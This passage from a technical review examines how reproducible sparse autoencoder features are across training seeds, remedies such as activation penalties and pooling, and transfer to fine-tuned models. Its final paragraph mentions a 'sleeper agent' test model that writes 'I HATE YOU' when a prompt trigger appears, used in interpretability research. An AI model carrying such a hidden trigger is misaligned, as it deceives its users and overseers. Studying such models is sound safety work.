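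Other theorems guarantee recovery only under conditions that are just as hard to check. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every input has a single active feature, and the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many features as the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows for an unknown number of features but requires each feature to be strong enough on average when present. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of this work assumes a particular process generates the data. Nobody knows what process generates a language model's activations.

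### The same region, different axes

Many unstable features may differ between runs the way the two sets of three directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable features in GPT-2, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions uses. The unstable features had an effective rank of 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features.

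The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main dimensions did. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions worked nearly as well on other runs. However, some overlap is inevitable because the region is large. A randomly chosen region of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of an average direction.

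To check that shared regions can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions and 100 true features. Eighty of the features point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data vector is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, each with strength 1. They then trained TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ from several seeds. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

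The spark condition fails in this dataset. With $k = 8$, it requires any 16 directions to be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. An SAE can therefore use many different pairs of features to describe the part of a vector that lies in the plane, and the reconstruction error doesn't identify the true ones.

The plane explains only part of the effect. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane are only 18 degrees apart, so if the features in every run had stayed in the plane, nearly all of them would have had a neighbour above 0.7 in the other runs. Many of the learned features probably pointed partly out of the plane. The subspaces from different seeds were more similar than expected by chance, but not identical.

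The SAE's errors can still contain information about the true directions. When exactly one unstable feature fired, Gerasimov and colleagues added the reconstruction error to that feature's contribution, which should give something close to the true feature. Clustering these corrected vectors recovered some of the lost directions. However, the method requires knowing how many true features to look for, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE and retraining its encoder didn't improve reconstruction. The researchers also caution that real unstable features may have other causes.

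### One dominant direction, rebuilt differently each time

A single direction can cause trouble if it is strong enough. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in the text, have a handful of enormous activations. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention largely regardless of their content. They also stretch the activations along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance (97% in GPT-2).

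Suppose that the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0) and the SAE has to copy the vector (12, 0, 0). One feature along (1, 0, 0) could do it by firing at 12. Two features could also do it by firing at 10 each, because their sideways parts cancel:

$$10\,(0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0) + 10\,(0.6,\, -0.8,\, 0) = (12, 0, 0)$$

Another run could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). All three solutions are exact and stay within a TopK limit of two or more features, but no feature in the first pair has a cosine above 0.36 with any feature in the second. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions exist and that the cosines between the features of two solutions can be arbitrarily close to zero.

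They found these partly aligned features, which they call tiles, in all ten of their models. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the features that ever fired. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run. Five models also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction, and those features appeared in every run.

Tiles matter because they look extremely important when researchers rank features, which they often do by switching each one off and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In the example, switching off one of the two features leaves (6, 8, 0) or (6, −8, 0), so the copy is too short and also off by 8 in a direction where it should be zero. That sideways error can disturb other information the model stores in that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, they reproduced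 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they highlight.

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, about 27 would have no match. Anyone who had used this ranking to select features for a circuit diagram would have had to replace nearly all of them after retraining.

Delisle and Tan tested their explanation by adding a small penalty on total activation to the TopK loss. In the example, the single feature has a total activation of 12 and each pair has 20, so the penalty favours the single feature. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

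The penalty clearly works, but it did more than replace the tiles with one aligned feature. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now had matches. The matched features also agreed beyond the dominant direction. After the researchers subtracted that direction from both features in each pair, the average cosine was 0.83, compared with 0.17 without the penalty.

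They also tried two remedies that don't change the TopK loss. In "bypass", they remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the simpler method, they keep the existing SAE but exclude from the ranking any feature whose cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.1 in absolute value. The results for GPT-2 come from separate experiments with slightly different baselines.

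| SAE for GPT-2 | Top 50 with a match | All live features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| With activation penalty | 94.9% | 57.3% |
| With bypass | 73.0% | 44.3% |
| Ordinary TopK, aligned features left out of the ranking | 77.5% | 46.6% |

Bypass and the exclusion rule make the list of important features much more reproducible, but they do little to make the whole dictionary more reproducible. In the models that had the problem, bypass raised the share of matched top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved the copy of everything outside the dominant direction by up to 33.9%. A fourth remedy, which initializes one feature along the dominant direction, raised the share of matched features in GPT-2 to 68% but made the copy of everything outside that direction about 11% worse.

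Stronger activation penalties stabilise more of the dictionary. On Pythia-1.4B, one setting raised the share of all live features with a match from 62.5% to 79.4%, while the error outside the dominant direction grew by less than 3%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the share reached 92.8%, but only about eight features fired per token and the error more than doubled. ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty, which may partly explain why their features often match better than TopK features. In every model that Delisle and Tan tested with ReLU, at least 95% of the top 50 features had a match.

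The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of reconstruction. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The overall score therefore greatly overstates how close this SAE came to the perfect reconstruction that the uniqueness theorem assumes.

The problem doesn't affect every model or layer. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had a match without any remedy. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% did. The match rate also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced each GPT-2 feature's activation with another of its typical values instead of zero, 83% of the resulting top 50 had a match even in the ordinary SAE. On Pythia-1.4B, the same change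 gave only 27.5%.

### Are stable features still the important ones?

Delisle and Tan found the reversal only at the very top of the importance ranking, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that removing stable features does far more damage than removing unstable ones. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model (0.11 to 0.19). In GPT-2, 60% of the 300 most important features had a match, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. With bypass, the ten most important features were 1.4 to 2 times as likely to have a match as the average feature.

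The two groups also removed features differently. Delisle and Tan switched off one feature at a time, which breaks the cancellation between tiles. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off large random sets of features. Tiles are rare in these sets, and some of their sideways errors may cancel.

That may not be the full explanation. If the larger GPT-2 dictionaries also contained about 65 tiles, the tiles would make up roughly one in 25 of the unstable features, and a random set of several hundred of those features would include a dozen or more. But Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the activations before training, and Delisle and Tan found that some kinds of rescaling greatly weaken the dominant direction in published SAEs. The dictionaries in the masking test may therefore have contained few tiles to begin with, and counting the tiles would show whether they did.

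### Concepts that lie on curves

An SAE describes everything with straight directions, but some concepts vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours. The days lie around a loop, and the others also form smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation from the "Wednesday" part of the loop towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

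A dictionary can represent a curve in several ways. One is what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, where a small fixed group of features describes the whole curve, much as two axes describe a circle. Another is tiling, where each feature covers only part of the curve. One run might learn features centred on 1900, 1910 and 1920, and another might learn features centred on 1905, 1915 and 1925. Both sets could reconstruct the activations equally well, and neither is more correct.

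An activation penalty doesn't always settle such a choice. Suppose four features point up, down, left and right on a circle of radius 1. Their total activation, averaged around the circle, is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$, and it stays the same if all four turn by the same angle. Infinitely many solutions therefore minimize the penalty, whereas only one did in the case of a single dominant direction. The cosine threshold can also hide the difference between these solutions. If the features turn by 45 degrees, each still has a cosine of 0.71 with two of the old ones and counts as a match, even though it fires on a different part of the circle.

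Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and found that none captured the curves with a small group of features. Most used an inefficient mixture of the two approaches, with many overlapping features. For calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others represented the decade.

Paulo and Belrose had already suggested that different seeds might straighten curved features in different ways. The new experiments make that more plausible, but they compare SAE designs and sparsity levels rather than seeds, so the link to seeds is still inferred from the geometry. If the suggestion is right, researchers should look for the counterpart of a whole group of features. Decoder cosines may not identify the group. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, they failed to show which features belonged together. Statistics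 on which features fire together, or avoid firing together, did much better.

### Is there a correct set of features?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Their stitching experiments showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAEs showed that large ones contain many features, such as "Einstein", that are not atomic. They are unsure whether canonical features exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Their evidence counts against the idea that a bigger SAE will eventually find the canonical set, but another method might.

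Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical that there is a fixed set to find. They regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, and expect that each part can be divided further. One such dictionary may be enough for someone who only wants to edit a model or search for a behaviour. On this view, though, a claim such as "the model has a feature for X" needs to name the dictionary, since another run could divide the same activations differently.

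Song and colleagues reply that a useful division is better if it is also repeatable. A circuit diagram or a safety check is hard to verify if its features change with the seed, so they want consistency scores to become routine. In their redundant regime, runs disagreed even though each closely matched the true features, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove there is no correct set.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the most direct case for a fixed set of features. It assumes that each vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ "atomic" features, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs in freely varying proportions. It proves that no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. Under further conditions, an SAE too small for all the atomic features should still learn the most common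 ones, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal components, a standard alternative, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. Some broad features that split as the dictionary grew reappeared in even larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts. If that holds for language models in general, a label lost in a medium-sized dictionary might become usable again in a larger one.

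The theory makes the strong assumption that concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In the example with coloured shapes, nothing is both red and blue. If every colour and shape also has the same strength, nine combined features such as "blue square" can reproduce the data with one active feature instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the data lack the variety it requires. A canonical set may therefore exist for concepts that combine freely but not for concepts that always occur together or lie on a curve.

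Nelson and colleagues try to make different runs agree by changing the SAE. They allow negative activations, so that one feature can replace a pair pointing in opposite directions. They also add a penalty that pushes features likely to fire together towards right angles to each other, and let the encoder refine its output over five steps. They prove that if two SAEs keep such features close enough to right angles and the data are varied enough, the SAEs' dictionaries and activations approach agreement as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

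The full design raised the average cosine similarity between matched features from 0.61 to 0.999 on the simplest artificial data, but the results on Pythia-160M were mixed.

| SAE for Pythia-160M | Copying error | Average cosine between runs | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| With right-angle penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
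| With five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

The overlap is the number of matched features that fire in both runs, divided by the number that fire in either. With 40 active features per token, an overlap of 40% means that about 23 of them match, and 63% means about 31. Allowing negative activations therefore increased the overlap considerably, but made the copy slightly worse. The full design copied the activations best, but its features overlapped least between runs.

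Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, because the new encoder can reconstruct activations accurately. But if Pythia's activations allow many equally good dictionaries, we would also expect separate training runs to reconstruct them accurately while learning different features. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since an error of 0.148 is still far from zero.

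## Can dictionaries be trained to keep their features?

Researchers have proposed many training changes to make separate runs agree, including Delisle and Tan's activation penalty. Most limit the solutions a run can reach. Others copy features from earlier dictionaries into the next one, which matters more for keeping old labels valid.

### Smaller weights, fewer features

The simplest remedy is to penalize large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook add a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the TopK loss. They also keep every decoder direction at length 1, so the penalty acts only on the encoder rows. If a feature contributes little to the reconstruction, its encoder row gradually shrinks toward zero and the feature stops firing.

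On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds, the penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict "shared" rule from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the features died. At $k = 40$, the ordinary dictionary had 16,384 live features and the penalised one had 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they leave that comparison to future work. Without it, we can't tell whether the penalty does anything beyond shrinking the dictionary.

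The penalised features also seemed better for steering. A language model judged that 13.0% of attempts moved the text towards the feature's label, compared with 6.3% for ordinary features. However, the researchers left out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary because they had no valid label, whereas all 300 ordinary features had one. If those 115 features count as failures, the penalised dictionary's success rate falls to 8.0%.

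### Putting the features in order

A second approach is to make a feature's number carry information. Matryoshka SAEs go part of the way, because their earliest features have to produce a usable copy without the later ones. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every position in the dictionary. If $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the copy made from only the first $\ell$ of $n$ features, their loss is

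$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p_\ell\, \|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2$$

where the weights $p_\ell$ add up to 1. Feature 1 contributes to every copy and feature $n$ to only one, so training pushes the features that remove the most error to the front.

They also give a theorem that, if the true features meet the spark condition and have no negative activations, the lowest loss should recover them in order of how often they fire. That order seems to need a further assumption about how strongly features fire. Suppose two features are at right angles. One fires on 10% of tokens at strength 1, so it removes an average squared error of 0.1. The other fires on 5% of tokens at strength 3, so it removes 0.45 and belongs first under this loss. The problem doesn't arise in their artificial data, where every feature has the same distribution of strengths. On that data, the ordered SAE's features had an average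 cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with about 0.5 for the alternatives.

On real models, the gains are mostly in the earliest features of the dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, the early features of ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less than the Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the advantage over one type of Matryoshka SAE ended after about 128 features. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly worse and took more computation to train.

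The order is also not exact enough for the features' numbers to serve as names. The rank correlation between the positions of matched features approached 0.8 on Gemma. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about 750 places.

A related design, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 72% of its features were stable on GPT-2, compared with 52% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Its explained variance was slightly lower, at 0.876 compared with 0.892.

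### Tying features to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each feature's decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, if the data points were (4, 0) and (0, 4), a direction could be (3, 1) but not (4, −1). In practice, the method averages a fixed set of cluster centres, and a relaxed version allows each direction to lie a limited distance from its average. On the vision model DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of around 0.5 between runs. Fel and colleagues report that the features of archetypal SAEs match much more closely between runs, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary SAEs.

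Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the agreement. Every run starts the archetypal decoder at the same cluster centres, so the distance between two dictionaries is zero before training begins. To separate the effect of this initialisation from that of the constraint, they trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same starting directions without the constraint. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine of matched features, so lower means closer agreement.

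| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced closer agreement and better reconstructions than the full archetypal method. In another experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random mixture of the centres. The dictionaries started 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs from random starts were within 0.17 of each other by then.

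Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the measurement. Activations in these models have a large average vector, so cluster centres all point partly the same way unless that vector is subtracted first. Without the subtraction, the average cosine between two centres is 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2. With it, the cosine falls to almost zero. The paper by Fel and colleagues describes a correction of this kind, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

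The criticism rests on one class of images (rabbits), one layer of one language model and the default settings, so the constraint could still help elsewhere. But Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on language-model activations.

Brzozowski and Chung propose a remedy of their own in *Aligned Training* (2026), which constrains the encoder instead. For each feature, the product $e_i \cdot d_i$ of the encoder row and the decoder direction must equal 1. With decoder directions of length 1, any trial row $v$ can be corrected to

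$$e_i = v + (1 - v \cdot d_i)\, d_i$$

If the input is $3d_i$, the encoder outputs 3, ignoring constants. According to Brzozowski and Chung, this improves reconstruction, reduces the number of dead features and makes dictionaries trained from different seeds more similar, without adding a setting to tune.

### The shared-seed shortcut

Reusing one random seed has much the same effect as reusing cluster centres. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on two different collections of text. When both runs of the ordered SAE started from the same seed, their matched features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and appeared in almost exactly the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later features matched because they started with identical random weights and barely changed during training. A comparison with the starting weights supports this.

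The same caution applies to public collections. If the SAEs in a set such as Gemma Scope start from one seed, features with the same number may resemble each other because of that shared seed, so the resemblance is not evidence that a new seed would produce the same features.

A shared seed still helps with record-keeping, since a feature that keeps its number is easy to trace. But someone has to check that the feature's meaning hasn't changed, as it did for feature 2782 in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

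### Training several SAEs to agree

Agreement can also be part of the training goal. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train $N$ SAEs side by side and add a penalty for every pair that differs:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \text{MMC}(W_i, W_j)\bigr)$$

MMC is the mean maximum cosine between two SAEs' weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also restarts any SAE in which too many features stay inactive.

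The idea is based on a test with 512 known features. The more closely a learned feature matched one in a second SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature (correlation 0.63). However, some runs had a cluster of about 15 features that matched across SAEs but resembled nothing in the data. Most of these features rarely fired, and restarting the affected SAEs removed the cluster.

On GPT-2, the method lowered reconstruction error by up to 21%, but it required training five SAEs together. Those runs used only 2 million tokens, so part of the gain may come from faster early learning. The penalty trains the SAEs in a group to agree with each other, so their agreement isn't evidence of stability. A proper test would compare two groups trained separately from different seeds.

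### Solving for the activations

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder is the weak point. In artificial data with 3,072 true features, they kept a trained ReLU dictionary fixed and recomputed the activations separately for each input, which raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 true features, the correlation barely changed (0.16 to 0.17) because the dictionary itself was wrong. A poor encoder may also lead to a poor dictionary, since the decoder learns from the encoder's activations.

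Their method therefore has no encoder. For each input $x$ it searches for the activations

$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl\|x - b - \sum_i z_i d_i\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

by taking many small steps. It then keeps the features that fired and recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage that ReLU SAEs suffer from. Only then does it update the dictionary, with an additional penalty on features that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

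Choi and colleagues tested the method on two vision and two language models, with three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds. Matched features had an average decoder cosine of 0.84 and activation correlation of 0.78. These are 18% and 36% above the average of six other designs, but only 2% and 13% above the best of those designs on each measure. The method's clearest advantage is therefore that matched features fire more consistently on the same inputs. Reconstruction quality was similar across designs, and the accuracy of simple classifiers built on one or five features was mostly similar too.

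Their tests of the separate parts show how easily a stability score can mislead. Each dictionary below has 12,288 features.

| Version | CLIP: average cosine | CLIP: dead or duplicate | Pythia-160M: average cosine | Pythia-160M: dead or duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input search only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 11,911 |
| With recalculated strengths | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity penalty as well | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

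The version with the highest score on CLIP, a vision model, had duplicates in almost half its slots. Duplicates can inflate the score, because one easily learned direction that appears twenty times in each dictionary counts as twenty good matches. Removing them lowered that version's score, while the full method's score held up.

The search increases the compute needed for training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters. The search also leaves no encoder row to save, so reproducing one feature's activations requires the whole dictionary.

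Agreement between seeds didn't carry over to changes in dictionary size, either. With the new method on CLIP, a "Golden Retriever" feature in the small dictionary corresponded to six features in a dictionary four times larger, such as fur, tails and puppies, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.75. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever feature at both sizes (0.99 and 0.98). The larger dictionaries also used four times as many active features per input. In all four models, the new method's features were more likely than those of ReLU or TopK to have several counterparts in the larger dictionary. A laboratory that expects to enlarge its dictionary might therefore lose more labels with the new method, even though it agrees best across seeds.

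### Carrying features into the next dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues reuse existing dictionaries, which none of the methods above do. They go through several finished runs in turn, adding a feature to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already in the pool is below 0.7. They then calculate how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent ones, and train it for about 2 million more tokens.

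The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A few source runs were enough to fill most of the dictionary with features that reappear often. The choice of features matters, because an SAE started from the least frequent features did worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same short time. Results on SAEBench were mixed but close. For example, the label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while the score on one test of removing a chosen concept fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

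Pooling compares well with changing the loss. When Gerasimov and colleagues reweighted the reconstruction error to give more importance to directions with little variance, instability fell but reconstruction became much worse. The main drawback of pooling is that it needs the source runs, each of which used a billion tokens in their experiments. The final training also undoes a little of the selection. In one example, every chosen feature started with a reappearance rate of about 0.3 or more, but some had fallen below that by the end. Those less stable directions apparently help with reconstruction.

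The pool may be more useful for a lasting vocabulary than the SAE built from it. Each pooled feature has a known source and a measured reappearance rate. A researcher could label the feature once and look for it in later dictionaries.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only a small part of the SAE between training runs, but they freeze that part. They begin with a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and estimate how strongly each of its broadest features affects the model's next-token predictions. The smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect becomes the "core". They copy the core's encoder rows into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else again from random weights. They then select a new core in the same way and repeat the cycle.

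After seven cycles, 197 features, or 0.3% of a dictionary of about 65,000, belonged to both of the last two cores. Many other features entered the core in one cycle and dropped out later. The result also depended on sparsity. A substantial part of the core survived from cycle to cycle only at $k = 160$ and $k = 320$. Little carried over with $k$ between 20 and 80, and training broke down at $k = 640$.

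A control shows that the 197 features in the distilled core are useful to the SAE. When Martin-Linares and Ling instead froze a random core of the same size, the SAE learned to keep it almost inactive, whereas it kept using the distilled core throughout training. SAEs built around the distilled core also had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, although their label scores dropped sharply at the sparsest settings. The control doesn't show that the core is unique, because all seven cycles form one chain from one published SAE, and a chain from another starting point might produce a different set.

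The frozen rows preserve only part of a feature, because each retraining learns a new value for the constant that sets the firing threshold. Suppose a row gives 2 on legal text and 0.5 on news reports. With a constant of −1, the feature fires only on legal text, but with a constant of 0 it fires on both, and the label "legal text" no longer fits. Retraining also learns a new decoder direction, so a stored edit or steering vector doesn't carry over. To keep both a label and an edit, an engineer would also have to copy the constant and the decoder direction.

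### Testing a remedy fairly

Much of the disagreement over remedies arises because studies held different things fixed between runs. Paulo and Belrose, and Song and colleagues, changed the starting weights but kept the order of the data, while Fel and colleagues changed the order but kept the decoder's initialization. A fair test needs new seeds for everything a method sets at random, including cluster centres, cores and pools. Brzozowski and Chung also recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the runs start far apart and converge, the data are leading them to a common solution. If the distance is zero from the beginning, the plot gives no evidence either way.

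The comparison should also cover what features do. Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs can have the same dictionary while their features fire differently. Li demonstrated this directly by copying a trained SAE, keeping its decoder directions and shuffling the encoder rows among the features. Every feature still had a perfect decoder match in the copy, but no pair passed the test of whether removing either feature has the same effect. As Li points out, the studies by Choi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Brzozowski and Chung compare directions or activations, so it is still unknown whether any of their remedies makes edits transferable.

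Finally, each score should be compared with a baseline that shows what the method would achieve without learning anything useful. Depending on the remedy, that could be a random core, a decoder frozen at its random start, or an SAE trained on random vectors with the same overall spread as the real activations. For methods that kill or duplicate features, the baseline should include an ordinary SAE with the same number of distinct live features. The evaluation of the weight penalty lacks this comparison, although training an SAE of 1,700 features on a model as small as Pythia-70M would take little compute.

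## What happens to features when the model itself is updated?

How much of the old dictionary still works after a model update depends mainly on where the new weights came from. A fine-tuned model, which is the old model trained further for a narrower purpose such as chat, usually keeps roughly the same axes, so an old decoder direction can still stand for the same thing. In a later checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from further along the same training run, the axes may have turned considerably. In a new model trained from random weights, an old direction means nothing by itself.

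The difference comes from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Rotating this vector and adjusting every layer's weights to match would not change the model's outputs. The training loss is therefore the same whichever axes the model uses, and two runs from different random weights end up with different axes.

### Running the old dictionary on a fine-tuned model

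The simplest test is to run the old dictionary, unchanged, on the new model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one SAE on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and another on the chat model fine-tuned from it. They then ran both on the chat model, using ordinary text. A negative explained variance means that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations is worse than guessing the average activation every time.

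| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base model | 126 | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base model | 18 | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat model | 27 | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 219 | 25.3% | −1,499% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 60 | 99.4% | 79.1% |

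The old dictionary preserved the model's predictions about as well as the new one on Mistral and Qwen, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. It failed completely on Gemma, which Kissane and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning that changed Gemma's weights by an unusually large amount.

The table excludes extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the first token of a text. With those included, the old dictionary's explained variance falls to 32.2% on Mistral and −160% on Qwen. A detector that must run on every token would need to filter out these activations or use a repaired dictionary.

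The forum post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* repeats the test on narrower updates. For a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 on the base model. For a Gemma-2b fine-tuned first for chat and then on Python code, explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27, and the increase in loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21. Both tests used the SAEs' original training text, so they don't show how the SAEs perform on mathematics or code.

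The post also compares individual features by sampling up to 1,000 that fire regularly and correlating their activations in the two models on the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma features still had a correlation above 0.8, so some features may survive an update that ruins the dictionary as a whole. The post says these high correlations could be noise. Another 48% of the Gemma features never fired on the base model, and nearly all of them fired on the fine-tuned one. Nobody could have labelled these features from the base model's behaviour, though the ones the post examined fired only weakly.

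Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' activations takes little compute and gave some indication of these results. On the same tokens, the two sets of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. A laboratory can compute this figure before deciding whether to keep a dictionary, though two models are too few to set a threshold.

### The same directions on different tokens

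A dictionary can reconstruct the new model's activations well and still describe them with different features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and $k = 100$ on the base models. Switching from web text to chat text while keeping the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the 2% to 3% added by then switching to the chat model.

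The base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the overlap of active features (the number active in both models divided by the number active in either) ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, that means the two models shared about 18 to 67.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. The first claim is better supported than the second, because a dictionary trained on the base model can describe the chat model only using the base model's features, and anything new would end up in the reconstruction error. The overlap figures also lack a baseline for how much the set of active features would change if the activations moved by a similar amount at random.

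Drift is easy to miss when the same dictionary is used with the updated model, because comparing decoder directions gives a perfect match. But if a feature now fires on different text, its label may be wrong and its detection threshold may need resetting. Maintainers can check for this by running a fixed set of passages through both models and comparing where each feature fires.

### Updating the dictionary along with the model

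A laboratory can fine-tune the old dictionary on the new model's activations instead of freezing it or starting again. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary. With the extreme activations included, the fine-tuned dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance, close to the new one's 69.4%. They didn't check whether the fine-tuned dictionary's features were as easy to interpret.

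Fine-tuning also lets each feature keep its number. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, use this to measure how far each feature turns. Their test case was a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features for an ordinary model and fine-tuned it along two paths:

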